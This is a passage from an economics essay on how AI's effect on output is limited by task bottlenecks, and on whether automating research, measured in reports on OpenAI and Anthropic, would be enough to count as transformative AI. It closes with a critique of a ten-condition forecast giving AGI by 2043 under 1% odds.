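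AI's effect on output depends on its cost as well as on the range of tasks it can do. The machine at the start of this discussion, which could not fit a boiler, did other work at a tenth of the usual cost. If AI did 95% of tasks at that cost, output would rise about sevenfold at a σ of 0 and eightfold at 0.5, compared with 20-fold and 400-fold if its work were free. Even if it did every task, output would rise only tenfold. Once AI can do nearly everything, making it cheaper can therefore add more to output than extending it to the last few tasks.

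### How easily tasks replace one another

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They rely on studies of how easily businesses replace workers with machines, which mostly find an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on σ because, when workers become expensive, businesses can also give machines some of the tasks that people used to do. The studies' estimates include this reassignment of tasks, which σ excludes.

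They also point to computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to owners of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought enough more of it to raise that share. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, described the same pattern in a conversation with Patel and suggested a pessimistic version of Moore's law, in which the value of a given amount of computation halves every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it.

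AI may have reversed this. Patel replied that an H100 chip costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips are now available, because smarter models make each chip more useful. This is a reason to be careful with past estimates of σ, which describe how businesses used machines that could do only certain things.

Software development offers more direct evidence about AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved changes to a project) by 40%. Interactive coding agents brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and autonomous agents to 180%. But developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately,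 and total app use did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks later in the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, even lower than the figure Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. As a rough illustration, suppose that this elasticity applies between coding and all the other work that goes into a release. If a 180% rise in coding leads to 30% more releases while the other work stays the same, unlimited coding would increase releases by only about 33% from the same starting point, so nearly all the possible gain would already have been made.

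The gap probably overstates the long-run limit, because developers who spend less time coding can spend more on testing and design. Commits are also a poor measure of useful work, since an AI agent may save its changes more often than a person does. But app use has not risen, which suggests a bottleneck outside software companies. Better coding can't increase the number of hours people have each day to use apps.

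### Where the workers and capital go

In the illustrative model, everyone who loses a task to AI finds equally productive work elsewhere. If σ is 0, the whole gain depends on this. For example, making factory work free would not increase the number of heating systems installed unless some factory workers learned to install them. If σ is 0.5, making half of all tasks free would double output if the displaced workers stayed idle and quadruple it if they moved to the remaining tasks.

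Jones and Tonetti assume that workers do not move to other tasks in an exercise that has attracted attention for its small results. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If AI automated it completely and made it unlimited, GDP would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3. They also consider AI that is infinitely productive at cognitive work, which they take to be half of all labour. Labour earns about two-thirds of GDP, so this work accounts for about a third of it. At a σ of 0.3, they find that GDP would rise by only 18%, although their formula gives 19%.

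That figure would be very different if people and businesses responded. If the displaced workers moved to the remaining human tasks, those tasks would have twice as many workers and GDP would rise by about 48%, even with no new capital. If businesses also added buildings and machines in line with output, GDP would eventually become 2.7 times as large. The illustrative model gives the same figure for 50% of tasks at the same elasticity. The model leaves out capital, but its results still hold if capital keeps pace with output and *s* is the share of *human* tasks that become free.

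These three results could describe one economy at different times. The gain might be close to 19% while displaced office workers looked for jobs, 48% once they had retrained, and 170% after decades of investment. The lowest figure would be the limit of what AI could do without robots only if workers and investors never adjusted.

Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel that two centuries ago the economist David Ricardo correctly foresaw that machines would take over the jobs of his time, but not that people would spend the savings on services and create new jobs. This kind of adjustment can be slow and painful. Imas gave the example of telephone operators, whose jobs took from 1920 to 1940 to disappear even though the technology to replace them already existed. The operators found other work, mostly for less money.

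### New tasks and the speed of automation

New tasks can make AI's effect smaller or larger. They become additional bottlenecks if people must do them and the economy cannot manage without them. Suppose AI makes half of the original tasks free. Suppose also that, for every two tasks AI takes over, one new human task replaces an automated task that the economy no longer needs. People then do 75% of all tasks instead of 50%. At a σ of 0.5, output rises by a factor of about 1.8 instead of four.

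That calculation leaves out that people often adopt new tasks because they lead to something better. Trammell imagined an economist in medieval Mongolia trying to predict the effects of automation. An economist who assumed that the range of goods would never change would predict that people would soon have all the yurts, yogurt and horse transport they could use, and would spend nearly all their remaining money on singers. In fact, people found many other machine-made goods to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. If AI keeps producing goods that nobody has thought of yet, bottlenecks in the production of today's goods may matter less.

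The formula also doesn't measure how quickly the gains arrive. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that growth cannot accelerate much until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links, which delays the largest gains. For example, computers can already invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Yet Jones believes that AI "will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era", as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports. The two views are consistent because a large effect can take a long time to arrive.

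Steady progress in automation can produce very uneven growth. If AI makes another 5% of the original tasks free each year and σ is 0, output grows by about 5% in the first year, 10% in the tenth and 100% in the nineteenth. Each 5% adds more to growth as fewer tasks remain, because automating it frees a larger share of the workforce's time. At a σ of 0.5, growth would reach 21% in the tenth year, when AI did only half of all tasks. This would meet Cotra's growth threshold, even though output would be only four times its original level.

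### Whether complementarity only brings large effects sooner

Christiano thinks complementarity between people and AI could only bring large effects sooner. He is right if the alternative is an economy run by AI alone. An economy can leave people out of the tasks AI does better without them, so having them available cannot reduce what it can produce.

Sanders was making a different comparison. AI that can do only some tasks has a smaller effect when tasks are strong complements than when they can easily replace one another. If half of all tasks become free, output rises 16-fold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.75, but only doubles when it is 0. A partly capable system can be useful because it complements people, but how useful it can be is limited by how strongly tasks depend on one another.

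The illustrative model can also be used to apply Christiano's proposed standard of comparing AI's impact with that of simulated people. Because output in the model is proportional to the number of workers, AI that does half of all tasks for free has the same effect as doubling the workforce if σ is 0, or quadrupling it if σ is 0.5. In the second case, an employer might not care whether the extra output came from uneven AI or from three simulated colleagues for every worker.

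But the equivalence fails when the number of simulated people is large. Adding simulated people would keep raising output as long as capital and natural resources kept up, while adding copies of an AI that never learned the other half of the tasks would eventually stop raising it. Such an AI could match the effect of doubling the workforce but fall far short of the effect of multiplying it by 100. Christiano's standard therefore has to specify a number of simulated people as well as a price.

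Christiano also argues that AI that can do most tasks should speed up the automation of the rest, because rising wages make automating them more profitable. In Jones and Tonetti's model, businesses automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker, and wages rise as people concentrate on the remaining tasks. A robot that fits a boiler for $500 will attract few customers while a heating engineer charges $100. If AI makes other work free and wages rise twentyfold, the engineer will charge $2,000, and the robot will be the cheaper option as long as its own price has not risen too.

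Some tasks may be impossible for a machine at any price, but often AI "cannot do" a task only in the sense that it would cost more than a person, and the cost of human labor will change. If human labor becomes more expensive, a parity definition that requires AI to work at human cost or less could become easier to meet.

### Korinek and Jones's scenarios for 2030

In the illustrative model, tasks become free all at once. Korinek and colleagues built a more realistic model in which AI gradually takes over work between 2026 and 2030. They divide workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, 62% of the workforce, include managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff. The second group is everyone else, such as builders and electricians. In the model, AI does not directly affect this group's tasks, and advances in robotics are left out.

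Each scenario specifies what share of the economy's tasks AI can do, how often people use it for those tasks, how much more productive it makes the work, and whether it replaces workers or assists them. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The economy can add capital, but only by paying the owners of capital a higher return. Korinek and colleagues do not say how likely any of their scenarios is.

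| Scenario for the start of 2030 | Share of all tasks done with AI | Productivity gain on those tasks | GDP compared with no AI | GDP growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 35% | 1.6% higher | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 57% | 8.3% higher | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | 123% | 32% higher | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI can do half of all tasks, and people use it for those tasks 60% of the time. It therefore does 30% of the economy's work, which includes almost half of all cognitive work but no physical work. Nine-tenths of this use replaces workers, and AI creates no new tasks for people. Growth reaches 15.4%, which supports the idea that AI can have a very large effect without matching human experts in every domain.

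Growth is rapid because AI spreads quickly. In the model, AI does about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026, and its share rises about twentyfold over the next three and a half years. The total gain is much less dramatic, with GDP about a third higher than it would have been without AI. The paper does not show how long this rapid growth could continue.

If those 30% of tasks became free, output would double in the illustrative model. Korinek and colleagues get a smaller gain because AI cuts the cost of the tasks by only 55%, capital is slow to expand, and many displaced workers are still looking for jobs. Unemployment reaches 11.9% overall and 17.9% among cognitive workers. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34% higher because the economy needs more of the work AI cannot do. Labour's share of national income falls from 60% to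 45%.

In the illustrative model, if AI eventually took over all the cognitive work, 62% of human tasks would be free, and output would rise about sevenfold at a σ of 0.5 and less than threefold at 0. Even these figures may be too high, because the cognitive group includes health professionals and teachers, whose work is partly physical. On these assumptions, AI that could do every office job but no manual work would raise output enormously, but by less than the twentyfold rise of the industrial revolution. To match that rise, AI would also have to do some physical work or lead to technologies that did.

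### Jones and Tonetti's longer view

Jones and Tonetti project several decades ahead based on how automation has progressed since 1950. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate when machines took over each one. For US private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

These estimates fit the official data well. At a σ of 0.3, the fall in the share of tasks done by workers from 67% to 19% should have made labour about six times as productive. Jones and Tonetti's measure of labour's productivity, calculated from official statistics, rose a little more than fivefold. They also estimate that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since 1950 would have been lost if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks.

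Jones and Tonetti's main estimate is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. This figure depends heavily on how accurately ChatGPT dated the automation of tasks. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum falls to 0.1 points.

They project two futures. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of automation in private business, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If AI can eventually do everything, income in this second future becomes infinite before 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop being useful at some earlier date.

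Jones and Tonetti also model a version of each future in which AI can never do the last 3% of tasks. Growth then eventually falls to about the rate at which people themselves improve, which they assume is 0.5% a year. Full parity therefore determines whether growth can continue without limit. But if AI follows the historical pattern, the economy looks the same for the next 75 years whether or not AI will ever be able to do the last 3%.

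The faster projection may still be too slow. It uses data on the computer industry that end in 2017, before language models could do much office work, and it doesn't cover an AI that learns new tasks faster than that industry automated them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks that weak links largely explain why economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do. The two groups also disagree about when automation will happen. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects AI to automate work earlier than Jones does and, partly for that reason, argues for far faster growth.

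### Which tasks really hold the economy back

Jones and Tonetti assume that every task is essential, which is convenient but probably too strict. Restrepo (2025) distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which the economy needs for unhindered growth, from *supplementary* work, which it does not. Electricity supply is plausibly a bottleneck, whereas an economy could keep growing without more stage magicians. In his model of an economy with AGI, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work. Output then grows with the supply of computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

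Restrepo assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work, but his distinction between bottleneck and supplementary tasks implies that permanent gaps in an AI's abilities would limit growth only if they included bottleneck tasks. An AI that could not do 10% of tasks might still allow unlimited growth if all of them were supplementary, but being unable to do a single bottleneck task might limit it. Counting the domains in which AI matches people therefore does not show whether growth would be limited.

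The distinction is hard to apply in advance. Trammell told Patel that, in a sense, nothing has yet been completely automated. A factory may have no workers on its production line, but people helped make its machines and mine its materials. Even for computers and electronics in the United States, only about half of the value added along the supply chain goes to capital. Any of the remaining human work could become a bottleneck if demand grew a thousandfold.

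Some bottlenecks may also remain after AI matches every human ability, because customers want a person. Imas described an experiment in which people offered real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had. They offered far less for the human-made print when there were 500 copies, but the number of copies didn't affect their offers for the AI-made one. Imas takes this as evidence that people pay partly for a connection with the artist.

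Imas expects people's preference for human involvement to matter in ordinary jobs as well as in performance. AI might do nearly all of a doctor's work while patients still paid for a person to deliver the diagnosis and offer support. Better AI would not change that preference, so even AI that matched human experts in every domain would leave some tasks to people. Imas acknowledges that economists have hardly any data on how much extra people would pay to keep a human involved. Without it, nobody can tell whether these tasks will occupy a few performers or most of the workforce.

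Weak links limit how much AI can add to output, but Jones points out that they may also make AI more dangerous. Production needs every link in the chain, so an attacker can stop it by breaking just one. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering and poor at everything else might raise GDP by only a few percent, yet somebody could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

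## Automating research as a sufficient ability

An AI that was superhuman at software engineering and poor at everything else could use that skill to build a better AI. If its successors learned the skills it lacked, its gaps would matter only temporarily. This suggests a definition between matching experts in every domain and producing measured economic growth, under which AI is transformative if it can do the work of scientists and engineers, even if it lacks other abilities.

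### Karnofsky's PASTA

*Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, by Karnofsky, uses the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that can "essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology. PASTA may be one system or many. Karnofsky expected companies to train different AIs to write papers, check them for errors and manage other AIs, until together they could do everything in research that once required a person. He wanted to avoid the "unnecessary baggage" of debates about AGI because he thought something narrower would be enough to transform the world.

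PASTA is a lower bar than matching human experts in every domain, because most jobs contribute little to research. An AI could qualify without being able to nurse a patient or look after a toddler. PASTA describes an ability rather than a level of economic growth, so AI could reach it years before economic statistics showed any change. It also omits a condition from Karnofsky's 2016 definition, under which AI could qualify through research only if people credited the resulting technology with a historic transition.

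PASTA is narrower than parity, but how much narrower depends on what "all of the human activities" includes. Read literally, the phrase covers breeding laboratory mice, assembling telescopes and recruiting patients for drug trials. An AI that could do all that would need excellent robots and would not be far from parity. If the phrase covers only thinking and computer work, PASTA is much narrower, but people would still limit how quickly experiments got done.

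The definition also leaves out cost and the size of the speed-up. An AI that replaced every scientist at the same cost and pace would automate research without accelerating it.

### From research to everything else

The argument that automating research would be sufficient starts with long-run growth. In the Cobb-Douglas model, doubling capital per worker raises output per worker by only about 26%. As long as people do the work, adding more machines can't keep incomes rising at a steady rate for centuries. Sustained growth requires better technology, much of which comes from research.

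Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, estimates that research makes up about 3% of the economy and that wages account for about two-thirds of research spending. Researchers therefore earn about 2% of GDP, or roughly 3% of all wages. If AI did that 3% of human work for free but discovered nothing new, output would rise by only 3–6% according to the bottleneck formula. Almost all of the economic effect of automating research therefore has to come from what the extra research discovers.

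AI research looks especially easy to automate because people do nearly all of it on computers. An AI that could do it might find cheaper ways to train and run AI, and the savings would pay for more AI researchers, who could find more. Karnofsky argues that this loop doesn't happen with ordinary computers because people still have to supply the ideas, and the human population grows slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves and run at different speeds. They would only have to be as good as people at making more PASTA systems, not cleverer than people.

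AI might acquire physical skills last. AI systems that do research could design better robots and better ways to train them, until a robot could fit a boiler. Matching human experts in every domain would then be a result of transformative AI rather than a requirement for it.

Christiano expected roughly that AI would automate research first, and that this research would then automate manual work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI would be slow to learn physical skills, and he replied that the harder those skills were, the more likely this order was. People can learn to do research after about 20 years of experience. Christiano thought that AI could run ten times as fast, and that most of the environments it would need for hardware and software research could be sped up by at least as much, so it could get the same experience in two years.

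Sanders accepted that AI might become excellent at AI research, then at many other tasks, and finally at teaching children to swim without any of them drowning. He still thought it very unlikely that AI would learn to do nearly every human task by 2043.

### Automating only some research tasks

AI will probably be able to do some research tasks long before it can do all of them. Benjamin Jones models what happens in the meantime. In his model,

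speed of progress = ζ × *Z*^φ × (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ)

Here *Z* is whatever the research is meant to improve, such as chip speed or survival from a disease. The variable *r* is the amount done of each research task, and ζ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as *Z* rises. The exponent θ measures how severe the bottlenecks are, and a θ of −1 is equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

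Jones mostly uses −1. In earlier work, he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about −1. They compared teams of different people, not teams with different machines, so this is only indirect evidence about AI.

In the model, a laboratory with a fixed budget uses a machine for a task only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would. In Jones's main example, machines initially do half of the tasks and account for a third of the spending. If AI made machines infinitely productive at the tasks they already do but took over no others, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast.

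Even that may be too optimistic, since much non-wage spending goes on buildings, microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI has no effect on half of non-wage spending, the speed-up is only 1.44 times. The table applies both assumptions to cases in which AI also takes over human tasks and is infinitely productive at them.

| Share of human research tasks AI takes over | Maximum speed-up if AI improves all equipment | Maximum speed-up if AI improves half of it |
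|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 75% | 36 | 9 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| 100% | No limit | 36 |

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. If AI improves all equipment, it can reach that threshold by taking over slightly more than half of human research tasks. If it improves only half of the equipment, it has to take over about 78%. PASTA, by contrast, requires AI to do all of the research.

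AI does not need to be infinitely productive either. If it improves all equipment and takes over 80% of human tasks, roughly a tenfold rise in the average productivity of research machines is enough. If it takes over only 60%, the rise has to be about a hundredfold, so extending AI to more tasks can achieve more than making it extremely good at a few.

Research tasks that still require people are a problem for some of the most ambitious predictions about AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AIs working at 10 to 100 times human speed. By Jones's calculation, these AIs could not speed up progress tenfold in any field where people still had to do more than half of the research tasks they do today. They might do so in pure mathematics or software design, which consist almost entirely of thinking, but drug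 development and particle physics depend heavily on experiments.

Fully automating research can also speed up progress only modestly. If machines took over every human task but were no more productive, on average, than research machines are now, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If they got no more done per dollar than people, progress would not speed up. A definition based on research therefore needs a condition on cost, as a parity definition does.

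Jones measures progress per dollar, so he doesn't account for the extra money that governments and companies might well spend on research if each dollar produced more discoveries. In his model, tripling the research budget triples the initial speed of progress, and research is a small enough part of the economy that this would be affordable.

But rapid progress in a few fields might do little for the economy. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", since slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. AI would have to accelerate most kinds of research to make overall productivity grow ten times as fast. He adds that a much smaller acceleration would still matter. Raising annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% would bring productivity to about 47 times its starting level after 150 years, instead of about 15 times.

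### Experiments and computing power

Some experiments take a long time no matter how capable the researcher is. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, even if an AI designed the drug quickly. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that the outside world also limits the speed of AI development. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra describes two ways this could happen. Developers of products such as self-driving cars have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

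These delays mainly affect the later steps of the feedback argument, when AI has to learn physical work. AI research needs few living test subjects, but it does need computing power to test ideas. If an AI company had a million automated researchers and no additional chips, most of the researchers might be waiting to run their experiments.

Better researchers can get more from the same chips by choosing more informative experiments. This weakens the objection that limited computing power will stop AI from accelerating research, but does not remove it, because anyone can learn only so much from a given number of experiments.

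OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In August 2026, the company's active experimenters ran more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. They were using AI agents more, but they also had much more computing power, so the agents may not account for all of the increase.

### Ideas that get harder to find

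Researchers usually make the easier discoveries first. Benjamin Jones cites evidence that φ is below 1 for both economic growth and Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. When φ is below 1 and research effort stays constant, the growth rate of *Z* falls as *Z* rises. A sudden improvement in AI would then speed up progress more at first than later.

But research effort would not stay constant if the feedback argument is right. Suppose *Z* is the productivity of AI and AI does all the research on improving itself. Every doubling of *Z* then also doubles the research effort. With constant effort, the growth rate of *Z* is proportional to *Z*^(φ − 1), but with the feedback loop it is proportional to *Z*^φ. The table shows the growth rate after *Z* has doubled, as a percentage of its previous value.

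| φ | Constant research effort | Research effort doubles with *Z* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 141% |
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| −0.5 | 35% | 71% |

With the loop, growth accelerates if φ is above 0, stays constant if φ is 0, and slows if φ is below 0. Evidence that φ is below 1 therefore shows that ideas are getting harder to find, but not that the loop will slow. A shortage of computing power would make acceleration less likely, because doubling AI productivity would then increase effective research effort by less than a factor of two.

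### Broad automation instead of research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make a different objection, arguing that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, not from research. They think people overestimate how much of past growth came from deliberate research rather than other sources such as capital investment. They also think doing a researcher's whole job takes such a wide range of abilities that an AI capable of it could do most other jobs too.

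Whether automating research would matter less than broad automation depends on how much AI would speed up research. Suppose research raises productivity by 1% a year. If AI doubled the speed of research, the extra growth would take about 70 years to double output. If AI made research ten times as fast, it would take about eight years. Making half of all tasks free would at least double output once the displaced workers had moved to other tasks.

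Automating research would also be hard to separate from broad automation in practice. Discoveries in AI research create value largely by helping AI do other people's jobs, and income from those jobs can pay for more research. Karnofsky recognised this when he wrote that AI short of PASTA might earn enough money, or make computing cheap enough, for PASTA to arrive sooner.

Erdil and Barnett's objection suggests that a transformation could happen without automated research, but it does not refute the claim that automating research would be sufficient for one. If AI took over most office work while humans still ran the laboratories, the economy might change enormously before anyone built PASTA, and people using a definition that required PASTA would recognise the change too late.

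### AI research inside the companies

AI companies are the best place to look for the start of the feedback loop. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

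In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

In a second report, published in November, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The company warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise does not measure improvement in the agents alone. Success also varied greatly by type of work, with a rate of 79% for monitoring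 training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If the headcount answer is accurate, a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, so agents are worth a 67% increase in staff. Comparing this with the 3.1 days of agents' work suggests that a day of an agent's work was worth about a fifth of a day of a person's work. This comparison is rough because the question was hypothetical and the use of agents had grown since August.

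Thomas Kwa has argued that AI can greatly increase how much code researchers write while speeding up their research much less, if other work is the bottleneck.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI that does the research alone. Calling it a major factor also doesn't show how much faster the research has become.

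The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, where a team from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October studying data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. On that estimate, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

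The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the whole argument.

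Unreleased models may explain why the acceleration is hard to see from outside. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of public models had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that it is reasonable to conclude from public models alone that the pace had barely changed, but argues that Anthropic's internal models rule out that conclusion.

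A doubling is much less than the tenfold acceleration that Benjamin Jones requires. In his model, AI could produce a doubling without taking over any human research tasks, if it became productive enough at what machines already do. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent the acceleration from continuing over the next year, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the gains compound. One doubling, measured at one company, is weak evidence that they will.

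One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is based on the pace of research instead of AI's ability to do it. AI meets the threshold when both progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much and automated research is a plausible cause. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. AI can therefore meet a definition based on research speed while people still decide what to study, although such AI would not meet Karnofsky's definition of PASTA.

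## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

Anthropic may already have doubled the pace of its own AI research, but nobody has built an AI that does all of a researcher's work. A forecast that AI would "automate research" by 2026 could therefore be right or badly wrong, depending on how the phrase is defined. Forecasts of AGI and transformative AI have the same problem, and recent ones range from before 2028 to 2116.

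### Definitions that guarantee one another

If any AI that meets definition A also meets definition B, then A cannot be more likely than B to be met by a given date. For example, AI that can do every task can also do most tasks, so someone who gives a 40% chance to AI doing every task by 2040 must give at least 40% to AI doing most tasks by then. This holds whatever one believes about AI, but it doesn't determine the gap between the dates when the two definitions are met, which could be a month or a century.

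Neither parity nor realised impact requires the other. AI could match every worker but go unused because laws forbid it, or it could transform the economy while still being unable to install a boiler. Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures. By 2040, AI has reached parity in 40 of them and transformed the economy in 30, including 20 where it has done both. That leaves 20 futures with only parity and 10 with only transformation. Another forecaster could, without contradiction, expect parity in 30 futures and transformation in 40.

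If the economic impact only has to be potential, the two definitions can again be put in order by date. Cunningham's calculation gives good reason to think that AI able to do every task cheaply could transform the economy if people used it. Anyone who accepts this should expect AI to reach potential impact no later than it can cheaply match human experts at every task. If matching them counts at any price, potential impact is much less certain to have arrived by then, because the AI might cost too much to use.

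*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), separates three events that people often forecast under one name: the first existence of a capability, its wide deployment, and the start of measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. After American factories began to adopt electricity, they took two to four decades to become much more productive. Software can spread faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but the number of users doesn't measure how much their work has changed.

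### Ten conditions and a probability of 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2023 contest entry is the best-known example of a strict definition producing a low forecast. Their definition required AI to do nearly all human work by 2043 for less than $25 an hour, including the cost of training and any robots it needed. They set the price above what 90% of the world's workers earned so that their conclusion wouldn't depend on minor disagreements about cost.

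"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" excludes several startling achievements, some of which might be enough under a definition based on economic impact. One is a warehouse industry with almost no human workers. Another is an AI as intelligent as a person that advises governments and writes best-selling books and well-cited scientific papers, but needs enormous computing power. The paper also excludes robots that could do most manual jobs but cost more than low-paid workers, and a clear trend showing that such machines would become cheap after 2043.

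They then listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the conditions before it had been met.

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Good robots become cheap and plentiful | 60% | 2.3% |
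| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not cause too much delay | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause too much delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not cause too much delay | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not cause too much delay | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depressions do not cause too much delay | 95% | 0.40% |

The condition about running costs lowers the forecast probability the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that the computers of 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years. On those figures, AI would need algorithms roughly 1,000 times as efficient as the brain's. They thought this was unlikely but possible, because they were very unsure how much computing AI would need.

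None of the ten probabilities looks extreme, and their typical value (the geometric mean) is about 58%, but the product of ten such probabilities is small. For the product to reach even 10%, the typical probability would have to be 79%, and for it to reach 50%, 93%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that a framework of this kind is almost bound to give low odds. They defended it by arguing that their conditions were general enough to cover every plausible route to AGI, and that they had adjusted each probability to fit a world in which the earlier conditions held.

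### Whether all ten conditions are necessary

Christiano's main objection to the method was that AI can fall short in one respect and make up for it in another. He compared the calculation to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above its average. Each quantity has a 50% chance of being above its own average, so multiplying the five chances gives 1 in 32. The true chance is 1 in 2, because a high value for one quantity can offset a low value for another. Similarly, very efficient algorithms would reduce the number of chips the world had to make.

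Sanders replied that the paper allowed for this, because he and Allyn-Feuer had combined a wide range of computing needs with a range of hardware costs before arriving at single figures. The reply is fair for those two conditions, but the paper does not treat the others the same way. If AI arrived early because the algorithms were easy to find, for example, wars and pandemics would have much less time to delay it past 2043.

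Christiano also doubted the estimate of the brain's computing power. If it were right, matching human vision should have taken millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet AI had already matched people on a range of visual tasks. Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate by a factor of 10 or 100, and that this would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. The final answer would then be between 0.65% and 0.9%, still below the 1% in the paper's title.

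Another critic in the same discussion thought the estimate for war ignored the earlier conditions. Much of the risk came from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, but a world that had massively expanded chip production might no longer depend on Taiwan. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the estimate might be too high. Lowering it makes little difference to the total, which rises to 0.57% without any risk of war and to 1.1% without any of the five sources of delay.

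The same critic's other objection matters far more. The paper included five kinds of event that could slow AI down but none that could speed it up. He or she suggested three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligence that supplied key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that poured money into AI. If each had a 5% chance of putting the world on course for AGI by 2043, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one of them did. The calculation is

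0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 ≈ 14%

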